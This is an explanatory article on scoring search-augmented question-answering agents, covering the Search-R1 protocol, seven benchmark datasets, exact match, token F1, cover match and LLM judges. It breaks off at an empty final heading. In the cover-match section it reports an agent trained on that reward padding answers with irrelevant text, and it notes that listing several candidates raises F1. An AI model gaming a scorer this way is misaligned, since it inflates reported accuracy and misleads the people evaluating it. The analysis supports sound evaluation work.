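# Measuring search-augmented question-answering agents: exact match, F1, and in-domain versus out-of-domain scores

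## Search agents and the datasets they are tested on

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, sending queries to a search tool and reading the results, and then gives a short final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these agents with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves documents once and gives them to the model with the question. In a search agent, the model's output determines whether to search, what query to send and when to stop. Early agents relied on written instructions or on imitating example transcripts. Many research groups now train them by reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error on questions with known answers.

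To compare agents, researchers test each one on a fixed set of short factual questions, most of them answerable from Wikipedia, and check its answers against the reference answers stored with the questions, called gold answers. They usually score by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a gold answer after minor changes to capitals and punctuation. Token F1 also gives partial credit for shared words. Datasets that also supplied training questions are called in-domain, and the rest are called out-of-domain. Studies in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters.

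### One episode, step by step

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind and printed several of its transcripts. Much of the later work borrows their set-up. One transcript begins with the question "Where is the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single 'Revenge' based?" This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires linking two or more facts, usually from different documents. The two hops here are from the song to the company and from the company to a city.

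The agent first writes, between reasoning tags, that it needs to find the company. It then writes a query consisting of the singer's name, the song title and the words "distributed company", and ends it with a closing search tag. When that tag appears, a program outside the model pauses the model, sends the query to the search tool, inserts the returned passages into the transcript between another pair of tags, and lets the model continue writing. The top passage describes a mixtape called *Revenge*, which Empire Distribution released in May 2017.

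Now the agent writes that the distributor is Empire Distribution and that it still needs the location. Its second query is simply "Empire Distribution location". This brings back a passage on the company, with headquarters in San Francisco and further offices in New York City and Atlanta. The agent writes that it can answer, puts "San Francisco, California" between answer tags, and the episode is over. The gold answer is the same string, so the answer counts as correct. (The question concerned a single and the first passage a mixtape of the same name. The agent passed over the difference, and here it did no harm.)

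The prompt Jin and colleagues used is only a few sentences long. It tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, search any number of times, and answer without lengthy explanation. But the program allows at most four actions and cuts retrieved text at 500 tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the program inserts a line asking it to rethink. Jin and colleagues left out any advice on how to break a question down because they wanted to see what training alone would produce.

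### From final answer to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward. For each practice question, the model generates a full episode, a program extracts the final answer from between the answer tags, and a scoring rule converts that answer into the reward. Search-R1 uses exact match as the rule, so the reward is 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in better-than-expected episodes more probable and those in worse-than-expected episodes less probable.

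What counts as "expected" depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the same team also tried, does without the second network and compares several attempts at one question with each other. In the standard form of GRPO, attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives the advantage

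*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the agent makes five attempts and two match the gold answer, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a second score for the quality of the search itself.

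Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from the training update, since the model did not write them and should not learn to imitate them. They also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The plain exact-match reward does not depend on the queries or on what the passages held, so an agent that guessed "San Francisco, California" without searching would have received the same reward of 1.

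### The seven datasets

Seven datasets recur across this literature. Three consist mainly of single-hop questions, which one passage can usually settle, and four of multi-hop questions.

| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Hops | Test questions | Sample question (some paraphrased) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Natural Questions | Queries that people typed into Google | 1 | 3,610 | What does the zip in zip code stand for? |
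| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts; collected from the web | mostly 1 | 11,313 | What did L. Frank Baum call his Hollywood home? |
| PopQA | Facts in the Wikidata database, turned into questions | 1 | about 14,000 | What is George Rankin's occupation? |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers, using Wikipedia | 2 | 7,405 | Which satirical novel is the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* best known for? |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Hand-written rules applied to Wikipedia and Wikidata | 2 or 4 | 12,576 | Who is the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*? |
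| MuSiQue | Single-hop questions from older datasets, chained together | 2 to 4 | 2,417 | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? |
| Bamboogle | Written by hand to defeat a web search engine | 2 | 125 | Who was US president when superconductivity was discovered? |

Several of these datasets were not originally built to test search. Natural Questions paired each question with a Wikipedia article, and the task was to find the answer in it. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made the open version now in use. They discarded the articles, kept only questions with short answers, and dropped answers longer than five tokens, which left each question with a set of accepted answer strings. They also discarded the evidence documents in TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, had gathered for their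 95,000 question-answer pairs.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the two sets of questions were written differently. People who type a query into Google do not know the answer, so their questions reflect a real need for information. But annotators then had to find the answers with the help of automatic tools, and may have picked up those tools' biases. Trivia writers already know the answer when they write a question, and their questions tend to contain hints. The full version of the sample question above, for example, mentions that Baum wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

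PopQA's questions were generated from Wikidata rather than asked by people. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, sampled triples of subject, relation and object, converted them into questions, and calculated how popular the subjects were. They wanted to study when a model can rely on facts stored in its parameters and when it needs retrieved text.

Among the multi-hop sets, *MuSiQue* has the most elaborate construction. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) started with single-hop questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including Natural Questions. They paired questions so that the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" leads to Hifikepunye Pohamba. They then dropped pairs if a trained model could answer the second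 question with the linking name hidden. Crowdworkers rewrote each remaining chain as a single question. The longest chains have four steps. One asks when Napoleon occupied a city that the reader must identify by going from a style of decoration to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother, Maria Theresa, and then to Vienna, where Maria Theresa died.

HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote their two-hop questions directly, without such a filter. Some questions require following a chain, and others require comparing two people or things. 2WikiMultiHopQA is built from rules that are fewer and more regular than MuSiQue's chains, and Trivedi and colleagues think this makes it easier for large language models. Bamboogle has only 125 handwritten questions, which a popular search engine could not answer directly, although Wikipedia holds the evidence for each.

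In their original reading-comprehension form, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supply ten paragraphs with each question and MuSiQue supplies twenty, including those needed to answer it. Search agents are not given these paragraphs. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, keeps only the questions and answers, and its agent searches all of Wikipedia for evidence.

The table's "test" counts for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are for development sets, which the datasets' makers published for checking systems while they were being built, but which agent researchers now use for final scores. MuSiQue's development set contains 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions, so slightly more than half of it needs only two steps. The PopQA count is rounded. *A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over the three single-hop datasets that weight every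 question equally, and these averages can be reproduced only if PopQA has a little over 14,000 questions, which agrees with the table.

### The Search-R1 protocol

An agent's score depends on the test dataset, the data it was trained on, which documents it can search and how many of them it receives. Jin and colleagues chose a training and retrieval setup that others could easily copy, and it has become a common default.

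The training set combines the training questions of Natural Questions (79,168) and HotpotQA (about 90,000), roughly 170,000 in total. Training ran for 500 updates of 512 episodes each, which under PPO is about one and a half passes through the set. The starting models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. An additional experiment used the 14-billion-parameter version.

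The corpus, the collection of documents the search tool can return, is English Wikipedia as of 20 December 2018. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues prepared it in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) for an earlier generation of systems. They removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages, then split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each headed by its article's title.

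The search tool uses E5, a dense retriever. It represents each passage and query as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. The passage vectors can be computed in advance and stored in an index, so only the query's vector has to be computed at search time. The advantage over keyword search is that a dense retriever can match different words with similar meanings. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage uses the word "villain".

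For each query, the agent receives the top three passages, or about 300 words of Wikipedia text. The final score is exact match, computed separately on each of the seven datasets. Jin and colleagues held the retriever, the corpus and the number of passages constant across the retrieval-based methods they compared, and gave the trained competitors the same training questions. Differences between these methods' scores should therefore come mostly from training or prompting rather than from a better search engine.

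Papers of 2026 still use this protocol, mostly with models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. A2TGPO, a training method from Tencent and two universities, is typical. It is tested with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, using the Search-R1 search tool, E5, three passages and exact match. The paper gives two practical reasons for this choice: a local copy of Wikipedia needs no paid search service, and other groups can reproduce the conditions. The setup does not match Search-R1's exactly. A2TGPO's agents may call the search tool six times and write far longer responses than Search-R1's did, and an answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

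Some papers use a shorter version with only the four multi-hop datasets, but their tests differ. *ReSearch* used the full question sets and the 2018 Wikipedia, trained only on MuSiQue, and retrieved five passages per query. In *ARBOR*, Liu and colleagues used 725 questions, with 200 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and all 125 from Bamboogle, following splits from two earlier projects, Tool-Star and ARPO. Their agents, which had 4 to 14 billion parameters, searched Google and received ten results per query. A HotpotQA score in *ARBOR* is therefore based on 200 questions and the live web, while one in *A2TGPO* is based on 7,405 questions and the 2018 Wikipedia.

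## Exact match and token F1: definitions and disagreements

Search-agent research took exact match and token F1 from reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, each answered by a span of text from the passage. Its one-page scoring program, the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, marks answers automatically, and later scorers reuse parts of it almost word for word.

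### Normalisation

Before comparing two answers, the program normalises both. It converts them to lower case, deletes punctuation, replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with spaces, and shortens every run of spaces to one, in that order. "The Beatles!" and "beatles" then become the same string. *ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same steps for a recent search agent.

The rules can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The program deletes hyphens rather than replacing them with spaces, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and no longer matches "s block". Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found this case when they checked twelve systems' answers to 301 Natural Questions items by hand. The program also deletes decimal points, so "39.7" and "3.97" both become "397", and an answer that is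 wrong by a factor of ten counts as an exact match. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the program deletes the word "a". The program keeps accents and the en dashes between years, because its punctuation list covers only the marks on a standard English keyboard.

### The two formulas

Exact match on one question is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to a normalised gold answer, and 0 otherwise.

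Token F1 ignores word order. It treats each answer as a bag of words, meaning the words it contains and how often each one occurs. (A token here is just a string of characters between spaces, not one of the word pieces that a language model reads.) Let *p* be the number of words in the agent's answer, *g* the number in the gold answer, and *c* the number they have in common. A word that occurs twice in one answer and once in the other adds one to *c*. Then

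precision = *c* / *p*

recall = *c* / *g*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*p* + *g*)

Precision falls when the agent adds words that aren't in the gold answer, and recall falls when it leaves out words that are. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. If the agent's answer shares no words with the gold answer, F1 is 0.

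When a question has several gold answers, the program computes each score against every gold answer and keeps the highest. The dataset score is the average over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also scored people this way. Crowdworkers had given at least three answers to each test question, and the team treated the second as a prediction and the others as gold answers. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from optional words. For example, "monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. The two scores can therefore differ by about ten points when people mostly agree about the answers.

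### Where the difference between the scores comes from

On any one question, F1 is at least as high as exact match. If the predicted and reference answers are identical, they share every word, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 1. If they differ, exact match is 0, and F1 is never negative.

One rare exception is the band name The The, which normalises to an empty string. The original program then gives a correct answer an exact match of 1 but an F1 of 0, because two empty strings have no words in common. A later scorer, in a file called *squad utils*, sets F1 to 1 when both answers are empty.

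Leaving that case aside, the whole difference between the two averages comes from answers that share words with a gold answer without matching it:

mean F1 − mean exact match = *s* × *m*

Here *s* is the share of questions whose answer partly overlaps a gold answer, and *m* is the mean F1 of those answers. If *s* is 20% and *m* is 0.6, F1 exceeds exact match by 0.12. The other 80% of answers don't affect this gap. It also doesn't depend on whether the partly overlapping answers are right, as the following cases show.

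| Gold answer | Agent's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Right? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Barack Obama | Barack Hussein Obama | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | yes |
| June 4, 1925 | June 4, 1926 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | no |
| not guilty | guilty | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | no |
| United States | USA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| June 4, 1925 | 4 June 1925 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | yes |
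| Brazil beat Germany | Germany beat Brazil | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | no |

Exact match rejects all six answers, though three are right. F1 gives full marks to a reversed football result and nothing to "USA".

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from real systems' answers to SQuAD questions. For a question in complexity theory, the answer "P is not equal to NP" has an F1 above 0.8 against the gold answer "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. "Napoleon" scores 0 against "Napoleon's", because deleting the apostrophe leaves "napoleons". "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm". Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring.

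The right answers that Kamalloo and colleagues found among exact-match failures have F1 scores that are just as scattered. By the formula above, "B. R. Ambedkar" has an F1 of 0.33 against "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", "ordinary citizens" has 0.67 against "citizens", and "in the Gospel of Luke" has 0.86 against "Gospel of Luke". The year "1524" has 0 against "the 16th century". Accepting every answer above some F1 threshold would not fix this, because right and wrong answers can have the same score. Any threshold that accepts "ordinary citizens" also accepts the wrong answer "June 4, 1926".

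Bulian and colleagues also object that F1 is symmetric. Swapping the agent's answer and the gold answer doesn't change the score, so adding a useful detail lowers it as much as leaving out a necessary one.

### How two agents can change places

Two agents can rank in opposite orders under exact match and token F1, because F1 gives partial credit and agents differ in how much of it they earn.

| | Exact answers | Partly overlapping answers (F1 of 0.67 each) | Answers with no overlap | Exact match | F1 |
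|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Agent A leads by 0.10 on exact match, but agent B leads by 0.23 on F1. B's partial credit is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.33, which more than offsets its having one fewer exact answer. F1 reverses an exact-match ranking only when the trailing agent's extra partial credit exceeds its exact-match deficit.

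Which agent is better depends on B's five partial answers, but the scores are the same whether those answers are all like "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" or all like "June 4, 1926" for "June 4, 1925". B has nine right answers in the first case and four in the second, while A has five in both.

Real systems can also rank differently on exact match and F1, usually with smaller margins than in constructed examples. In results that Kamalloo and colleagues list for the full Natural Questions test set, R2-D2 leads EMDR² on exact match (52.4% to 51.5%) but trails it on F1 (59.0% to 59.5%). Both systems predate search agents. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports reversals between trained search agents on some datasets.

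### Habits that earn partial credit

Agents most commonly depart from the gold answer by adding words. If an agent repeats a gold answer of *g* words and adds *k* more, its F1 is 2*g* / (2*g* + *k*). One extra word lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 when the gold answer has one word, but only to 0.89 when it has four. Exact match drops to 0 in both cases. An agent that writes "President Barack Obama" for "Barack Obama", or "Portland, Oregon" for "Portland", loses far more on exact match than on F1.

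Dates behave differently because the agent replaces words rather than adding them. Replacing one of *g* words with a wrong one gives an F1 of (*g* − 1) / *g*. A full date has three words, so an agent that gets the day and month right but the year wrong still scores 0.67. An agent that answers with only the same wrong year, "1926", scores 0.

Exact match and F1 also differ on answers that list more than one candidate. Suppose an agent is undecided between two names of equal length that share no words, and one of them is the gold answer. Picking one at random earns 0.50 on average under either score. Giving both names, separated by a comma, always earns an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67, so the agent gets a higher average F1 by listing both than by guessing.

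Exact match and F1 differ most when a system answers in whole sentences. In the sample that Kamalloo and colleagues checked by hand, OpenAI's InstructGPT answered from memory, without a search tool. Given only the question, it scored 12.6% on exact match and 27.5% on F1. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 50.5%. Human readers accepted 71% of its answers without the examples and 76% with them, a much smaller gain, so the examples mainly taught the model what an answer should look like. The dense passage retrieval system of 2020, which copies its answer from a passage, scored 45.9% and 52.3%, a difference of about six points.

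### Why the difference varies by dataset

The gap between F1 and exact match differs by dataset, even for a single agent. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with exact match as the reward. The last column divides the gap by the share of answers that did not match exactly, which gives the mean F1 of those answers, including zeros for those with no overlap.

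| Dataset | Exact match | F1 | Difference | Mean F1 of answers that did not match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.107 | 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| PopQA | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.427 | 0.530 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.062 | 0.10 |
| MuSiQue | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.09 |
| Bamboogle | 0.453 | 0.489 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

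The raw difference between F1 and exact match is a poor measure of near misses, because an agent with many exact matches has few other answers that could receive partial credit. The difference is smaller on TriviaQA than on MuSiQue, yet non-matching answers on TriviaQA average about twice the F1. The datasets divide similarly for the team's 3-billion-parameter agent, whose non-matching answers average between 0.09 and 0.14 on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about 0.05 on PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Only Bamboogle moves from one group to the other, which is unsurprising because the dataset is so small.

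Answer length partly explains the gap between exact match and F1. If the gold answer and the agent's answer are both one word long, they either match or share nothing, so F1 equals exact match. Yes-or-no questions, single years and one-word names therefore narrow the gap. Longer gold answers, such as full dates, titles and descriptive phrases, allow more partial overlap.

Adding aliases, which are other accepted forms of a gold answer, can narrow or widen the gap between exact match and F1. Storing "Barack Hussein Obama" as an alias narrows it by raising that answer from 0 to 1 on exact match but only from 0.8 to 1 on F1. However, the program keeps the best F1 over all gold answers, so a long alias list also gives a wrong answer more chances to share words with one of them. "President Obama" has an F1 of 0 against "Joe Biden" and 0.5 against "President Biden". This may be why TriviaQA, whose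 alias lists are long, still gives so much partial credit to answers that do not match.

### Choices inside the scorer

Two papers can both report "F1 on HotpotQA" and mean different calculations. HotpotQA's own scorer, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, adds a rule to the SQuAD formula. If either answer is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" after normalisation and the other is not identical to it, F1 is 0. Suppose the gold answer is "yes" and the agent writes "Yes, both are American". The SQuAD program gives an F1 of 0.4 and HotpotQA's gives 0. The rule prevents an agent from earning credit for a stray "no", but here it also rejects a right answer. (The same file computes an F1 for the supporting sentences and a joint F1 for sentences and answer together. A search agent that returns only a short answer has neither.)

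The rule has spread beyond its dataset. PyTerrier, a toolkit for building retrieval systems, uses it in its general F1 measure. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), which trains search agents on questions about invented people, applies the rule to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but scores MuSiQue with that dataset's own version of F1. F1 columns in the same table therefore follow different rules.

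F1 can also compare whole answers instead of tokens. Kabra and colleagues use F1 as their training reward because their questions may have several answers, and they note that it equals exact match when there is only one. This is true if F1 compares whole answers and the agent gives only one, but not for token F1, as "Barack Hussein Obama" shows. In *PiCA* (2026), the formula for F1 uses sets of words rather than bags, so repeated words count once. Against the gold answer "New York, New York", the answer "New York" would have an F1 of 0.67 with bags and 1 with sets. The paper's formula for exact match also omits normalisation. Taken literally, it would reject an answer for a missing capital letter, though code often does more than the formula shows.

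*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward on HotpotQA that is 1 for an exact match, the F1 score if that is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. For example, a six-word reply that contains a one-word gold answer has an F1 of 0.29, so its reward is 0. The paper reports this reward as its final result, so its HotpotQA numbers are neither exact match nor ordinary F1.

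Scores depend on which gold answers the scorer loads. HotpotQA's scorer reads one gold answer per question, while SQuAD's accepts a list. If a dataset stores "USA" as an alias for "United States" but the scorer loads only the main form, the correct answer "USA" scores 0 on both exact match and F1. The loading code causes this, and few readers of a results table would think to check it.

The scorer also has to find the answer in the transcript. The prompt that Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1 ends with a sample answer, "xxx", between answer tags. A program that searches the whole transcript, including the prompt, and takes the first pair of tags would extract "xxx" for every question. Search-R1 treats all the agent's text between the tags as the answer, while ReSearch, by Chen and colleagues, takes only the contents of a LaTeX box inside the tags. If the reference answer is "San Francisco,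 California" and an agent writes "The answer is San Francisco, California" with only the place boxed, the response is an exact match under the ReSearch rule but has an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.75 under the Search-R1 rule.

Some episodes end without an answer, such as when the agent has used up its searches. The SQuAD and HotpotQA scoring programs keep these questions in the total and score them 0. Dropping them would overstate the performance of an agent that often fails to finish. For example, an agent that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 40 exactly right scores 0.40 over all questions but 0.50 over those it answered. Xu and colleagues plot both scores for one failing training run, and the curves separate as the agent stops giving answers.

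An evaluation can also omit questions without anyone noticing. An exact-match average over all 125 Bamboogle questions must be a multiple of 0.008. None of the Bamboogle exact-match scores in Xu and colleagues' tables is a multiple of 0.008, but every one matches a rounded multiple of 1/64, so their program probably scored only 64 of the questions.

A training reward curve may not match either score, because the reward can include credit for good format. In ReSearch, a well-formed answer with an F1 of 0 still receives a reward of 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows the effect of such a floor in one set of training runs. The reward peaked at 0.358 with the floor and 0.216 with plain exact match, but the peak exact-match rates during training were 20.5% and 21.6%, respectively.

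### Cover match

Cover match is meant to allow for extra words. It is 1 if a gold answer appears anywhere inside the agent's answer, and 0 otherwise. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call it cover exact match in *R1-Searcher*, and other papers call it substring exact match. For example, one question in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample has the gold answer "1995". The answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" is also right, but it scores 0 on exact match, 0.25 on F1 and 1 on cover match.

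Cover match is never lower than exact match when both use the same normalisation, because a string always contains itself. Cover match can be higher or lower than F1. For example, "June 4, 1926" scores 0.67 on F1 against "June 4, 1925" but 0 on cover match.

The weakness of cover match is that it doesn't penalize extra words. An agent that does not know which Austrian city a question is about can answer "Vienna, Salzburg, Graz, Linz or Innsbruck" and score 1 if any of the five is the gold answer. The same reply would score 0.29 on F1. Copying an entire retrieved passage into the answer tags would work even better on cover match. Song and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained an agent with cover match as the reward. The agent often gave long answers that contained the right answer along with irrelevant information.

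The words around a match can also make the answer wrong. If the gold answer is "guilty", the answer "not guilty" contains it and scores 1. Short gold answers are especially risky if the program matches strings of characters rather than whole words, because "Iran" occurs inside "Tirana" and "no" occurs inside "unknown". An agent that answers "unknown" to a yes-or-no question would then be marked correct whenever the gold answer is "no".

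Two measures of correctness can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as they did for two baselines that Song and colleagues tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They scored each answer by cover match and by an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether the answer agrees with the gold answer. IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates retrieval with step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.492 on cover match when run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.114 with the judge. Self-Ask, which prompts the model to write and answer sub-questions, scored 0.336 on cover match and 0.478 with the judge. Long replies that happen to contain the gold answer could produce this pattern, as could very short gold answers. The judge also makes mistakes, but these alone are unlikely to explain IRCoT's drop from 0.492 to 0.114.

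### Which papers report which score

No single score was standard in 2025. Li and colleagues compared the test conditions of seven projects: Search-o1, R1-Searcher, Search-R1, ReSearch, R1-Searcher++, DeepResearcher and ZeroSearch. The table below gives the scores they list, adds ReSeek, and extends the R1-Searcher entry using that project's own paper.

| Agent (2025) | Exact match | F1 | Cover match | LLM judge |
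|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Search-o1 | ✓ | | | |
| Search-R1 | ✓ | | | |
| ReSeek | ✓ | | | |
| ReSearch | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| R1-Searcher | in later analyses | in later analyses | ✓ | ✓ |
| R1-Searcher++ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| DeepResearcher | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| ZeroSearch | | | ✓ | |

The entries for Search-o1, R1-Searcher++, DeepResearcher and ZeroSearch come only from Li and colleagues' list. They deserve some caution because Li and colleagues include TriviaQA in the training data for Search-R1, when Jin and colleagues used HotpotQA instead.

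The choice of metric often depends on what researchers count as an answer. Chen and colleagues added a judge because they considered exact match too strict for an agent that searches freely and replies in ordinary language. Li and colleagues kept exact match to make their results comparable with Search-R1's.

Papers from 2026 still use different metrics. *Search-G1* (2026) measures accuracy by exact match alone, *AutoSearch* (2026) reports both exact match and F1, and Kabra and colleagues report F1 on real-world questions.

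The choice of metric can distort comparisons between papers. On HotpotQA, R1-Searcher reports that its 7-billion-parameter agent scores 58.0% on exact match, 65.4% on cover match, 71.9% on F1 and 75.0% with the LLM judge. Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter agent scores 43.3% on exact match. Comparing that figure with R1-Searcher's main cover-match result gives R1-Searcher a 22-point lead, but about seven of those points come from the difference in metric. The other 15 reflect differences in training questions, retriever and Wikipedia edition as well as in the agents' abilities.

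## Whether a matching answer is a correct answer

Exact match checks whether an agent's answer is the same string as the gold answer. A looser test is whether the two answers mean the same thing, but people who read a results table mostly want to know whether the agent's answer is true. These three tests can give different results, as two Natural Questions items from Kamalloo and colleagues show. One asks what Beijing was previously known as. The gold answer is "Peking", but "Jicheng", a different former name, is also right. The other asks for the largest ethnic group in Mexico. The gold answer is "K'iche", but the right answer is "Mestizos", so an agent that answers "K'iche" matches the gold answer in wording and meaning but is wrong.

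### When one answer can replace another

Bulian and colleagues define answer equivalence as a one-way relation. Given the question and the passage, an agent's answer can replace the gold answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. For a question about acquired causes of immunodeficiency, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can therefore replace "HIV/AIDS", but "HIV/AIDS" can't replace the longer answer because it leaves out a cause.

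The team collected 23,260 human ratings of 17,655 answer pairs to find out how often non-matching answers meet this definition. All the questions came from SQuAD, and the answers came from systems that copy a span of text from the passage. Raters saw the question, the passage, the gold answer and the system's answer. They first said whether the two answers were completely different. If not, they said whether the system's answer conveyed at least the same information as the gold answer, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. A pair counted as equivalent only if the rater said yes to this second question. Raters who said no recorded whether the system's answer had removed or added something. Two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although none was an exact match.

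Bulian and colleagues report that, in these ratings, the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar wherever F1 is above zero. An answer scoring 0.6 would therefore be about as likely to be right as one scoring 0.3. A later passage in the paper says that almost all answers with an F1 above zero were equivalent, but this is hard to reconcile with its own examples, such as "June" for "every June", which raters rejected at an F1 of 0.67. F1 still carries some information. With a well-chosen cut-off, it classifies 83% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 55% for exact match, which rejects them all.

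The other objection is that F1 ignores the question. The team trained BEM, a classifier built on a small language model, to predict the ratings. On one system's answers, it was 89.3% accurate when given only the two answers and 90.7% accurate when also given the question. The objection is sound, but the question seems to matter in few cases in this data.

### What people accepted on a second reading

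In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues had people judge whether answers were true, rather than whether they were equivalent to the gold answers. Two annotators read 1,490 question-answer pairs from twelve systems without knowing which answers were gold, and could look up facts with a search engine. A third annotator settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. Human-judged accuracy was on average 24 points higher than exact match. The gain was smallest for the dense passage retrieval system, at 13 points, and largest for InstructGPT. With examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked eleventh on exact match but first on human-judged accuracy, almost three points ahead of EMDR², the leader on exact match.

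About half of the 493 correct answers that had failed exact match meant the same as a gold answer. Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, only some of which are in the dataset. For example, the United States Postal Service is a valid example of a government monopoly but was not among the gold answers. Another 15% differed from the gold answer in precision, as "1960" differs from "July 4, 1960". Ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers accounted for 14%. Even a perfect test of whether two answers mean the same thing would therefore have rejected some correct answers.

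The study probably misses wrong answers that were scored as correct. The team added the accepted answers to the gold lists and rescored the systems, so an answer that matched a wrong gold answer apparently still counted as correct.

### How closely judges agree with people

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models as LLM judges. Eight other models, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters, answered questions from four reading-comprehension datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Quoref and DROP), with the relevant passages in the prompt. Two authors then labelled 1,288 answers to 161 questions as correct or incorrect. The table gives the average correlation of each scorer with these labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For F1, an answer counts as correct if its score reaches the threshold.

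| Scorer | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---:|
| Exact match | 0.220 |
| F1 of at least 0.8 | 0.237 |
| F1 of at least 0.7 | 0.242 |
| F1 of at least 0.6 | 0.379 |
| F1 of at least 0.5 | 0.404 |
| F1 of at least 0.4 | 0.432 |
| F1 of at least 0.3 | 0.451 |
| Judge: Mistral 7B | 0.653 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 |
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.847 |

Even the weakest judge beats F1 at its best threshold, and this holds for each of the eight answering models. But the 161 labelled questions probably over-represent mismatches, where exact match is least informative. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to them matched exactly, although it scores 61% exact match on the larger Quoref set, and a random sample is unlikely to produce that difference. I trust the order in this table more than the size of the differences.

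### Two scores for the same search agents

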